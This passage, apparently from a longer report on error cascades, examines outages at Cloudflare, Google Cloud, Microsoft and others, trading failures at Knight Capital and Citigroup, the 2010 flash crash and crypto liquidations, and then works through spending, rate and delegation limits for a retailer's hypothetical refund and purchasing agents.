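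On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions caused it to put duplicate entries into a file, which doubled in size. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine in the company's network, where it exceeded the size limit of the software that read it. Cloudflare (2025) dates the first serious failures to 11:20 UTC. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduces the resulting crash message, which records a call to "unwrap" on an error. In the programming language Rust, "unwrap" takes the result of an operation if it succeeded and halts if it didn't.

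The software that produced the file should have enforced the size limit, but only the programs that read the file checked it. When they detected that the file was too large, they crashed, though they could have rejected it and kept the previous one. The machine-learning model did not cause the fault, and a simple list of banned addresses could have failed in the same way.

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected that an attacker was flooding the network with traffic, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack*. After finding the file responsible, they stopped its distribution and restored an earlier version. Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive, writes in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that traffic returned to normal at 14:30 UTC, a little over three hours after the outage began. Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as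 strictly as those its customers supply, and to add more kill switches for individual features.

Google Cloud had failed in a similar way five months earlier. In June 2025, a policy record with blank fields entered the database behind the service that authorises customers' requests. The database copied the record worldwide within seconds. The service had no code to handle blank fields, so it crashed when it read the record. Engineers stopped the crashes by switching off the part of the program that read the new policies. But restarting copies of the service all queried the same database at once, and the surge prolonged the outage. Google promised to let requests through when an authorisation check malfunctions and to distribute global data in stages.

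In both cases, the program that crashed had worked the day before, and only its data had changed. Releasing new code in stages gives little protection if a data file can reach every machine at once.

Both incidents are error cascades in the sense that one component passed bad data to others. The components that read the data crashed, which made the failure obvious within minutes, although its cause was not. In the retailer's kettle incident, by contrast, each agent accepted the wrong record and kept working.

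### Microsoft 365, November 2026

The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 had a much slower start. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*, Microsoft introduced the defect in a fix it first deployed in July. The fix reached servers worldwide over several weeks and caused no visible trouble for more than three months. The defect affected gateway servers, which handle connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Under certain workloads, parts of a program waited for one another to release a shared resource until the server stopped responding. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and less powerful machines, and it was more likely to appear on newer machines with more processor cores.

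Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that exposed the defect. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination within normal operating limits for servers without the defect.

When some servers stopped responding, automation sent their traffic to the rest. If the total traffic stays the same and a share x of the servers is out of service, each remaining server carries

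1/(1 − x)

times its usual load. About 14% of capacity was offline at the start, which raises the load by 16%. If half the servers are out, the load doubles, and at 80% it is five times the usual level. Each failure therefore makes the next more likely. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. A barrier between sections of the network should have contained the failure, but a separate problem prevented it from working.

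Published accounts disagree on two details. IBTimes UK, which used Microsoft's preliminary findings, attributes the missing 14% to an unrelated issue from the previous day, while the later report attributes it to planned maintenance. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*, which draws on the later report, applies the 80% figure only to servers in North America.

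The outage began at 16:20 UTC. According to El Cronista, engineers took until 19:20 to establish that the problem was a shortage of working servers, not a surge in traffic. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* reports that they exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats and struggled to understand what was happening because diagnostic information was scattered across several systems.

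Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier. Waiting traffic also overwhelmed servers that came back, and they stopped again. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install a corrected version, restart it again and return it to use. They did this in groups and restored traffic gradually. The main disruption ended after 23 hours and 50 minutes. Emails waited in queues, and Microsoft found no business messages permanently lost.

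Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* reports that Microsoft plans to change how it redistributes traffic, divide gateway capacity into separate partitions, make its failure zones smaller and alter how Teams responds to a failure. These changes address how failures spread, so they would help even if the next defect were different.

Microsoft also wants to get urgent security fixes from detection to safe worldwide deployment within an hour, after an earlier fix took five to six days. That would give attackers less time to exploit a flaw. But a rollout that short can't expose a fix to a full day's traffic, and in this incident even several weeks of rollout and three months of use didn't reveal the defect.

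### The bank and NSA outages of November 2026

Several other American institutions had outages within a week of Microsoft's, and many people suspected a common cause. The operators gave different explanations:

| Date in November | System | Operator's or officials' explanation | Link to patches for flaws found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Microsoft 365 | Defect from a July fix, exposed by load | Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause |
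| 13 | Air traffic network | Network upgrade flooded an older system with data | None established |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Senator's office alleges one |
| 17 | Apple services | Internal update | None established |
| 17 | NSA classified network | Routine maintenance | Intelligence director confirmed one |

The evidence is strongest for the outage at the National Security Agency (NSA). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the agency was installing patches for a flaw announced the month before, which researchers had found with heavy help from AI. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) describes this as the only recent outage explicitly and publicly tied to AI. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that the NSA itself spoke of "scheduled routine maintenance". The two accounts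 are compatible, since installing a patch is maintenance, but neither explains how the patch disabled the network or whether one component brought down another.

The claim about banks is weaker. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly installed patches to both the NSA outage and the "banking outages". Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, so his office may have information that the public lacks. Three unnamed people gave the *Washington Sun* a similar account of private talks between bank executives, the NSA and Congress. In *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, Stanciuc (2026) repeats that account but notes that her publication had not verified it.

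JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for the outage. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites a Fox Business report in which an FBI official traced the disruption to software the bank had released earlier that day. This supports a faulty change as the cause, but the release could have contained a security patch, a new feature or both.

Counting several separate bank failures is also misleading. Forlini lists outages at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase. But a Chase spokesperson quoted in Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* said other banks slowed down only in transactions with Chase. US Bank said its systems had not been "directly impacted", according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. Customers of several banks reported problems to an outage-tracking website,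 but a customer whose payment to a Chase account fails can't tell which bank is at fault. One failure with effects at other banks fits these statements better than three independent failures.

The air traffic outage on 13 November had a different cause. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide after contractors replacing copper cables with fibre overloaded an older system with data. No published explanation connects the failure to a security patch. The Business Times also mentions a second, unspecified problem at a radar facility in Texas, and according to Mother Jones the FAA had not yet announced an underlying cause.

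Later statements didn't settle the matter. Clayton told members of the House that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". In late November, ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* quoted experts who disagreed. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was "fairly confident" that the rush to fix newly revealed flaws was the main cause. Vasant Dhar of New York University objected that nobody had fully explained the outages beyond saying that patches had caused them.

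### A cascade, or more fixes than anyone can test?

There were cascades within individual November outages, most clearly at Microsoft, but the outages together were not one cascade. Nobody has shown that a failure at Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase or the NSA caused a failure at any of the others, and cutting every connection between them would probably have changed nothing. The outages were also not a common-cause failure in the strict sense, because no single fault appeared in all of them.

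Some of the institutions may have been under similar pressure to change their systems quickly. Microsoft's November security release addressed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the wider increase in published flaws to AI. People must still assess each flaw and, for many, test and install a fix. A fix installed quickly may break something, but attackers may exploit an unfixed flaw within days of its disclosure.

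The volume alone could cause more outages, even if testing stayed as careful as before. Suppose each fix has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something at a particular company, independently of the others. The chance that a batch of n fixes breaks at least one thing is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 6% for 63 fixes and 71% for 1,235. If haste doubled the risk of each fix but the batch stayed at 63, the chance would rise only to 12%. No company runs every product that Microsoft patches, and fixes in one package are not independent, so these percentages are not estimates of real risk. They do show why a company could see more failures without any decline in the quality of its work.

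Approving fixes more carefully may not help much if the approver lacks the necessary information. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the approver sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. The retailer's clerk likewise sees only a complaint record marked "defective".

Patching probably doesn't explain the whole week of outages. Large systems fail often, and several failures close together attract attention that each would not get alone. ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages* quotes researchers at the consultancy Forrester, who call the incidents "ordinary failures inside extraordinarily complex systems". Microsoft's outage, which has the most detailed public explanation, also doesn't fit the theory of rushed patches well. Its faulty change went out over weeks, and the tests missed the fault because they didn't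 resemble real conditions, which more time would not necessarily have fixed.

The operators' change records could settle the question by showing whether each failed change was a security fix, whether someone had shortened its testing, and whether the normal tests would have caught the defect. Without those records, the NSA outage supports the explanation based on AI-found flaws, while the bank outage remains a plausible but unconfirmed example.

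### Spread by load and spread by data

| Outage | How the failure spread | How fast it spread | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | An empty address record, then mostly load | Immediate in one region, with limited effects elsewhere | Manual repair, throttling, restarts, failover switched off |
| Cloudflare | Bad data | Across the global network, through a file refreshed every few minutes | Distribution halted, earlier file restored |
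| Google Cloud | Bad data, then load from restarts | Worldwide within seconds | Faulty part of the program switched off |
| Microsoft 365 | Load | Most gateway servers in under two hours | Change reversed in groups of servers |
| JPMorgan Chase | Delayed transactions | To other banks the same day, not globally | Not published |
| NSA | Not published | No spread outside the agency reported | Not published |

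Bad data spread fastest because it moved through systems built to distribute data quickly, such as Google's policy records and Cloudflare's feature files, which every location needed soon. The same systems can help with the repair by replacing a bad file with a good one everywhere. Load cascades took longer to develop and to end. Cloudflare restored normal traffic in about three hours, while AWS needed more than 14 hours and Microsoft almost 24.

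A few incidents can't establish a general rule, and Google's outage shows that the two mechanisms combine easily. Once the policy problem was under control, the restarts created a load problem. How fast a change rolls out is also a poor guide to how long the outage lasts. Microsoft's faulty fix took weeks to reach servers around the world, but by the time it caused trouble, it was too old for the usual rollback tools to remove quickly.

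## How have automated trading systems turned one error into many?

The outages of 2025 and 2026 mostly left people unable to use a service, whereas a faulty trading system can carry out unwanted transactions at full speed. Each transaction is a deal with another firm, so the system's owner usually can't reverse it.

An order is an instruction to buy or sell, for example 100 shares at no more than $20 each. Unmatched orders wait in the exchange's order book. A firm's position is what it holds or owes as a result of its trades. A long position gains when the price rises. In a short position, the firm has sold something it must later buy back, so it gains when the price falls. Market makers are firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the small gap between the two prices. Liquidation means closing a trader's position by force, usually because the trader's deposit no longer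 covers the losses.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, took in customers' orders and split them into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure back nine years:

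1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a running count of the shares already traded, which told it when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
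4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and on the eighth server the flag still switched on Power Peg.

When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth kept sending small orders for each customer order, however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but didn't send that information to the router.

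According to the SEC's press release (2013), Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 for each. The SEC's legal order instead counts 4 million executions, or completed trades. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. This left it with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on them, an average of about $10 million for each minute the fault ran.

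Knight had a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. The wording may also have made the error seem harmless, since anyone who remembered Power Peg knew that Knight had retired it.

The attempted repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and flagged orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is usually sensible, but the old code had been harmless only because no incoming orders carried the flag, and Knight restored it on 1 August while flagged orders were arriving.

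Knight had several limits in place, but none stopped the router. One required order prices to be within 9.5% of the best price on the market, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 orders had. Another set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but Knight had not connected it to the router, so exceeding it had no effect. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so an automatic block at $2 million would have acted almost at once.

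Staff had to monitor positions on a screen. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but the account collected trades from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

The SEC describes a simpler check that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This check would not have required anyone to know about Power Peg, because a router that sends out more shares than customers asked for must be wrong. Knight had the evidence of its mistake in its own systems, whereas only evidence from outside the chain could expose the mistake in the retailer's kettle incident.

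Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in an earlier error, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices. Knight fixed that system but, the SEC found, didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case under the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connections to exchanges.

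### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's software did something its owner never intended, but the algorithm at the centre of the official account of the flash crash followed its instructions. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

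*May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* is a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. It centres on an asset manager's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The manager wanted to protect a $75 billion portfolio against falling prices and sold the contracts using an algorithm set to make up 9% of trading volume, without regard to price or time.

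High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought much of what was sold early on. They don't hold large positions for long, so they soon resold the contracts, often to one another. Every resale added to the trading volume, and the algorithm responded by selling faster.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback can get. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract that the algorithm sells changes hands n times in total. If the algorithm always makes up 9% of the volume, the volume per minute is

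V = 10,000/(1 − 0.09n).

| Times each contract changes hands (n) | Total volume per minute | Algorithm's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 990 |
| 5 | 18,200 | 1,640 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |

The formula has the same form as the expected total for spreading errors, 1/(1 − R), with 0.09n in place of R. Above n = 11, the volume has no stable level. The 9% target let the algorithm sell more as its own sales pushed up the volume, so it did not work as an authority limit. Selling a fixed number of contracts per minute would have broken this loop, and so would an instruction to stop if the price fell too far.

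As prices dropped, many automated traders bought less or withdrew. The fall also spread from futures to shares. When futures trade below the value of the underlying shares, traders can buy the futures and sell the shares, which pushes share prices down. Some market makers met their duty to quote a price with "stub quotes", bids as low as a penny that they never expected anyone to accept. Once the serious buyers had gone, an order to sell at any price could execute at such a quote.

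An automatic control paused E-mini trading in the futures market for five seconds, and prices then recovered. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but one recovery is weak evidence that trading halts work in general.

CME Group accepted much of the official account but disputed the weight it gave to the asset manager. During the steepest part of the fall, which lasted three and a half minutes, the asset manager accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the market was already rising, and fewer than 37,500 while the market was falling. CME Group has an interest in showing that its market worked properly, but its figures make a runaway version of the feedback loop unlikely, since an algorithm that was keeping pace with volume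 would have stayed near 9%. The algorithm could still have contributed to the fall if its earlier sales used up the willing buyers, so that others' selling did more damage.

Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* puts more weight on the links between markets, offering "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage across them broke down. Arbitrageurs buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, which connects sellers in one market with buyers in another. Without them, a large seller depends on whoever is trading in the same market. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article about the study, prices drifted apart across trading venues just before the crash, and the stocks where this happened first were also the first to crash. On this account, the failure started when a link between markets broke, and cutting more links would not have contained it.

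A third explanation involves Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain. He practised spoofing, which means giving a false picture of supply or demand by placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his conduct had contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash. The following year he agreed to pay more than $38 million (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016). He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book on several days, including 6 May. This was not an admission that he caused the crash, and some academics consider it highly unlikely that he could have.

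These explanations can all be partly true, but anyone designing a control has to choose among them, because a price condition on the selling algorithm would have done little about spoofed orders or broken arbitrage.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Unlike Knight's router, which had no effective limits, Citigroup's London trading systems had many. On a British bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The order form had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

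The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, follows the basket through each layer of controls:

| Layer | Stopped at this layer | Still in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as typed | Nothing | 349 orders, $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single orders | 58 orders, $248 billion | 291 orders, $196 billion |
| Entry to the algorithmic trading system | 7 orders, $7 billion | 284 orders, $189 billion |
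| Suspensions during trading | 242 orders, $163 billion | 42 orders, $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The amounts in the table add up except in the last row, which lists $24.6 billion although subtraction gives $26 billion. The difference equals the $1.4 billion sold, so the FCA may have counted only the shares left to sell.

The controls and the cancellation kept 99.7% of the basket off the market, but the amount sold was still 24 times what the trader had intended. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The percentage of orders blocked is therefore a poor measure of safety when the original error is large enough.

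A trader could override the order system's soft blocks but not its hard blocks. The main hard block applied to single orders above $2 billion. The average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion, so most were under the limit. In principle, a basket of 349 orders could have reached $698 billion without triggering the block. The imaginary retailer's cap of £50 a refund has the same weakness, because 300 wrong refunds of £40 would all pass.

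From 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had only a soft block. The FCA concludes that a hard block on the total would have cancelled every order.

A single pop-up window listed 711 warnings from soft and hard blocks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the second British regulator involved, counts 65 hard blocks among them in its *Final Notice* (2024). The window showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could override all the soft warnings without scrolling. A trader who had to dismiss long lists of warnings would have had little reason to expect this one to be different.

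Missing market data weakened two other checks, which may have looked like separate safeguards. The trader looked at a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended $58 million sale. The soft block on the basket's total also lacked the data to calculate a value, and its warning read only that the total "cannot be found".

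Other fields available to the trader displayed the basket's true value, and a final window showed the remaining total as $196 billion before the trader clicked "OK".

The basket then reached an algorithm that spread the sales over the day in line with usual trading volumes. Citigroup used it to get a good average price, but it also slowed the mistaken sales. They averaged about $100 million a minute for just under 14 minutes. Faster selling could have put far more of the basket on the market before anyone reacted.

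During those minutes, Citigroup's trading system suspended 242 orders. A limit on the rate of messages caused at least 226 of those suspensions. A control that halted trading in any share whose price had moved by 15% suspended only eight orders. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and never reviewed it. According to the FCA, the old setting would have stopped more orders.

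The team that normally watched the algorithm was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its members were phoning other desks and checking news services to find out why the market was falling. Another monitoring team had a filter that hid 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders and followed up four hours later. The trader had found the error at 9:07 a.m. while checking a colleague's booking on a risk screen.

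The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately, without following a trade across them. Separate tests could show that the order system's $2 billion block worked and that the algorithm divided sales correctly. Only a test that ran a wrong basket through all the systems, starting at the first screen, would show how much of it reached the exchange.

Within two weeks Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard block on London baskets and cut the limit on single orders to $250 million. It also returned the price threshold to 5%. The new block would have stopped this error, but it is still 69 times the size of the intended trade, so another control would have to stop a mistaken $3 billion basket.

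### Crypto markets, 10 and 11 October 2025

Citigroup's error shrank in value at each layer, but in the crypto markets of October 2025, the safety mechanism itself passed losses on. The exchanges involved offer perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader puts down a deposit, called margin, and takes a much larger position. With $1,000, she might buy $10,000 worth of contracts, and a 10% fall in the price would wipe out her deposit.

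The exchange's software tries to sell her contracts before that happens. The sale lowers the price slightly, which may force the software to sell other traders' contracts too. Suppose forced sales of $100 million lower the price by 1%, and each 1% fall forces another $80 million of sales. Each dollar of forced sales then causes 80 cents more, so R is 0.8 and the first $100 million grows to $500 million in total. If buyers withdraw and the same sales lower the price by 1.5%, R rises to 1.2. The cascade then grows until buyers return or there are no positions left to liquidate.

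*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the branching of forced sales as "subcritical", the equivalent of R below 1. The study covers seven crypto crashes but could measure the branching directly only in the October crash, because its detailed trading records start in May 2025. A value below 1 still allows a large cascade, such as the fivefold growth in the example above. But it suggests that the October crash needed a strong push from outside, and the study links the crash to sudden news about tariffs.

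Price data gave little warning of the October crash. Research has found that before some crashes, prices take longer and longer to settle after small disturbances, but it found no such sign before this one. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) argues that the danger was visible in the order books, which held too few offers to buy. The two findings are compatible because a price can look calm when few buyers remain. A circuit breaker that monitored only the price could not have reacted until the fall began.

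October's crash also involved collateral. *Where does the criticality live* (2026) calls it a "collateral-depeg cascade", in which a token accepted as a deposit lost its intended fixed value. If an exchange values such a token at the price on its own market, a brief drop there reduces the value of the deposits of everyone who uses it. The exchange may then liquidate traders whose bets are doing well. Using a price drawn from several outside markets would make this less likely. It is unclear how much of October's selling began this way.

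When prices fall very fast, the exchange can't sell in time. If the trader with the $1,000 deposit loses 15% on her $10,000 position, she owes $1,500 and the exchange is $500 short. An insurance fund covers such gaps first. If the fund isn't enough, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which closes winning traders' positions and takes part of their gains. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes it as a last resort that spreads losses over the winners by a published rule.

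The rule can hurt traders who hedged their holdings. Suppose a trader owns $1 million in bitcoin and holds an equally large short position as protection. The price falls by 20%, and the exchange closes the short. She keeps most of the gain on it, but her bitcoin, now worth $800,000, has no protection. Another 10% fall costs her $80,000. If she sells the bitcoin to avoid that loss, she adds to the selling.

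Exchanges accept this because, as *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out, they often can't recover a debt later in crypto systems where users hold their own assets. A rule has to restore the exchange's solvency immediately. The paper cites reports that several large exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, used auto-deleveraging on 10 and 11 October.

The best figures come from Hyperliquid, because it runs on a public ledger. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* reports $2.1 billion in liquidations over 12 minutes, which left a shortfall of $304.5 million. Hyperliquid's rule took $704.6 million from winning traders, which was about 2.3 times the shortfall, or about $400 million more than required. The paper calls this an eightfold excess, which doesn't follow from its figures.

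*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) finds that, in its sample, Hyperliquid closed $2.047 billion of positions by auto-deleveraging, with many accounts partly or fully closed within five minutes. The $2.1 billion above is a similar amount but measures something else. The two figures may partly count the same contracts from opposite sides, so adding them would be a mistake.

Totals for the whole market are much less certain. Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so *Where does the criticality live* inferred forced sales during the day from other trading data. A market-wide total therefore depends on estimates for one of the largest exchanges, and nobody outside Binance can check those estimates against the original records.

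### What was missing in each case

| Case | Limit or rule in place | What was missing | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Price cap on orders, account limit with no automatic effect | An enforced limit on total positions | Almost certainly |
| Flash crash | Sales tied to 9% of volume | A price condition | Partly, since others did most of the selling |
| Citigroup | Hard block on each order | A hard block on the basket's total | Yes, according to the FCA |
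| Crypto, October 2025 | Margin rules for each account | An independent price source for collateral | Unclear, since news also drove prices down |

All four cases had a limit, but it applied to a quantity that could stay within bounds while the total grew. Each of Knight's orders could have an acceptable price, and most of Citigroup's were below $2 billion each. The asset manager's algorithm could stay within its set share of trading volume as that volume grew. Crypto exchanges could apply the margin rules correctly to every account and still push the price towards the next liquidation.

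Knight and Citigroup could have fixed this themselves, because each controlled the system that sent its orders and could have counted everything going out and blocked the excess. A limit on the total also works without knowing the cause of the error, so it would have worked at Knight whether the surplus orders came from old code, a reused flag or an employee's mistake.

The asset manager could have capped its own sales in 2010, but not those of the traders who made up more than 95% of selling in the worst minutes. Similarly, a crypto exchange knows only the positions on its own books, though the same coins trade on many other exchanges. It can slow its own forced sales, but if prices keep falling elsewhere, the delay leaves it with a larger shortfall to collect from traders with profitable positions.

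## How much should one component be allowed to do on its own?

The trading firms limited the wrong quantities, such as the size of each order when the danger came from the total. A component's decision authority has several parts, and limiting one does not limit the others. The table applies seven kinds of limit to the imaginary retailer's refund agent, which now also works for an American branch and pays in dollars.

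| What the limit applies to | Example for the refund agent | Failure it bounds | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources and actions | Can pay refunds but not place supplier orders | Actions outside its job | Wrong use of a permitted action |
| Size per action | $50 a refund | One huge mistake | Many small mistakes |
| Rate | 60 refunds an hour | Runaway loops and retries | Slow, steady errors |
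| Cumulative total | $10,000 an hour | Any mix of errors that adds up | Harm that money doesn't measure |
| Duration | Permission expires after an hour | Forgotten or stolen credentials | Anything quick |
| Right to delegate | Can't pass its permission on | Authority that multiplies through helpers | The agent's own mistakes |
| Irreversible actions | Money leaves the account after an hour's delay | Permanent losses | Errors nobody notices during the delay |

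Limits on resources and actions are the most effective, because a component can't damage what it can't reach, whatever caused the error. The refund agent couldn't cancel a supplier order even if it received a thousand wrong verdicts. But such a limit can't block bad uses of a permitted action, such as the 300 kettle payments, without also blocking good ones.

A cumulative limit of $3,000 an hour allows the same total as the size and rate limits together, but it is more flexible because the agent could pay a legitimate $500 refund in a quiet hour. On its own, though, it would also allow a single mistaken refund of $3,000.

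Time limits usually apply to a token, a string of characters that a program presents to prove it has permission. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it a month later, but a component can still misuse it within seconds.

An action can often be reversed only for a limited time. The stock agent can cancel a supplier order free of charge until the lorry leaves. The retailer can make more of its actions reversible by delaying them, but this slows service for every customer with a valid claim.

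### The most a fault can cost

A cumulative limit adds a ceiling to the earlier formula for the maximum loss:

maximum loss = the smaller of (rate × value per action × time to detect and stop) and (cumulative limit)

Suppose the American refund agent can pay 5 refunds a second at $40 each, and staff need 10 minutes to notice a fault and stop it. Without a cumulative limit, the retailer can lose

5 × $40 × 600 seconds = $120,000.

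With a cap of $10,000 an hour, the agent stops after 250 refunds, which takes 50 seconds. The loss in that hour stays at $10,000 whether staff need ten minutes or fifty to respond. But the cap only limits losses within each hour, so a fault that runs unnoticed for ten hours can still cost $100,000 unless there is also a daily cap.

How much the agent can pay out also depends on how the software counts payments. If the count resets on the hour and the fault starts at 2:55, the agent can pay out $10,000 before three o'clock and another $10,000 straight after. Counting the last 60 minutes at every moment prevents this. If the software adds a payment to the total only when the bank confirms it 30 seconds later, the agent can pay out another 5 × $40 × 30 = $6,000 before the cap takes effect. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which governs algorithmic trading in the European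 Union, requires firms to count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* does the same calculation for a faulty trading algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody detects the problem for two minutes, the algorithm enters 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The firm would lose less than that because it would still own the shares. Knight Capital, for example, lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. A retailer that refunds a customer by mistake gets nothing it can resell.

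### When the cap is too low

The cap of $10,000 an hour covers 250 refunds of $40. Suppose a product recall brings 400 valid claims an hour for six hours. The agent pays 1,500 of the 2,400 claims, and 900 customers are still waiting when the rush ends. If new claims then fall to 100 an hour, the agent can pay 150 old ones each hour and needs another six hours to clear the backlog.

A cap of $16,000 would prevent the queue, but it would raise the most a fault could cost in an hour by $6,000. If such a fault happens once every two years and staff stop it within the hour, the higher cap costs at most $3,000 a year on average. If there are two recalls a year and each of the 900 waiting customers makes a phone call that costs the retailer $5, the lower cap costs $9,000 a year. On these invented figures, the retailer should raise the cap.

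A low cap can also start a load cascade, because the claims agent resends every verdict that the refund agent doesn't confirm. To avoid this, the refund agent should return a message that it has reached its limit and when it can pay again.

Firms that raise a limit for a busy period may forget to lower it, as Citigroup did with the price threshold it loosened during the pandemic. The European Commission lets a firm submit an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. Similarly, the retailer could respond to a recall by raising the cap for only that product, for one day.

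### Delegation can multiply authority

Agents can hand parts of a task to other agents, and some systems start those agents on demand. Suppose a purchasing agent with a $500 spending limit divides a job among 20 sub-agents, each with its own $500 limit. Together the sub-agents can spend $10,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. If each sub-agent can start 20 more with the same limit, those 400 agents can spend $200,000.

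Attenuated delegation means handing over a task with less authority than the delegating component holds. A sub-agent that compares prices needs no permission to buy anything, and one that buys printer paper needs access to only one supplier's shop for an afternoon. If every handover can only remove permissions, the last agent in a chain can't do anything that the first couldn't.

That guarantee covers the kinds of action sub-agents can take, but not their combined total. If twenty sub-agents can spend $499 each, each has less authority than the purchasing agent, but together they can spend $9,980. For anything that adds up, the limit has to apply to the total for all the sub-agents plus whatever the purchasing agent keeps for itself.

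The purchasing agent could give each sub-agent $25. This needs no coordination, but a sub-agent that finds a $40 item can't buy it even if the other 19 have spent nothing. A shared budget avoids this problem by having all 20 draw on one $500 account, with a separate program that deducts the price of each purchase before allowing it. If the sub-agents instead only check the balance before buying, all 20 can see $500 at the same moment and spend it 20 times over. One of the AWS Enactors caused a similar problem by acting on an out-of-date check.

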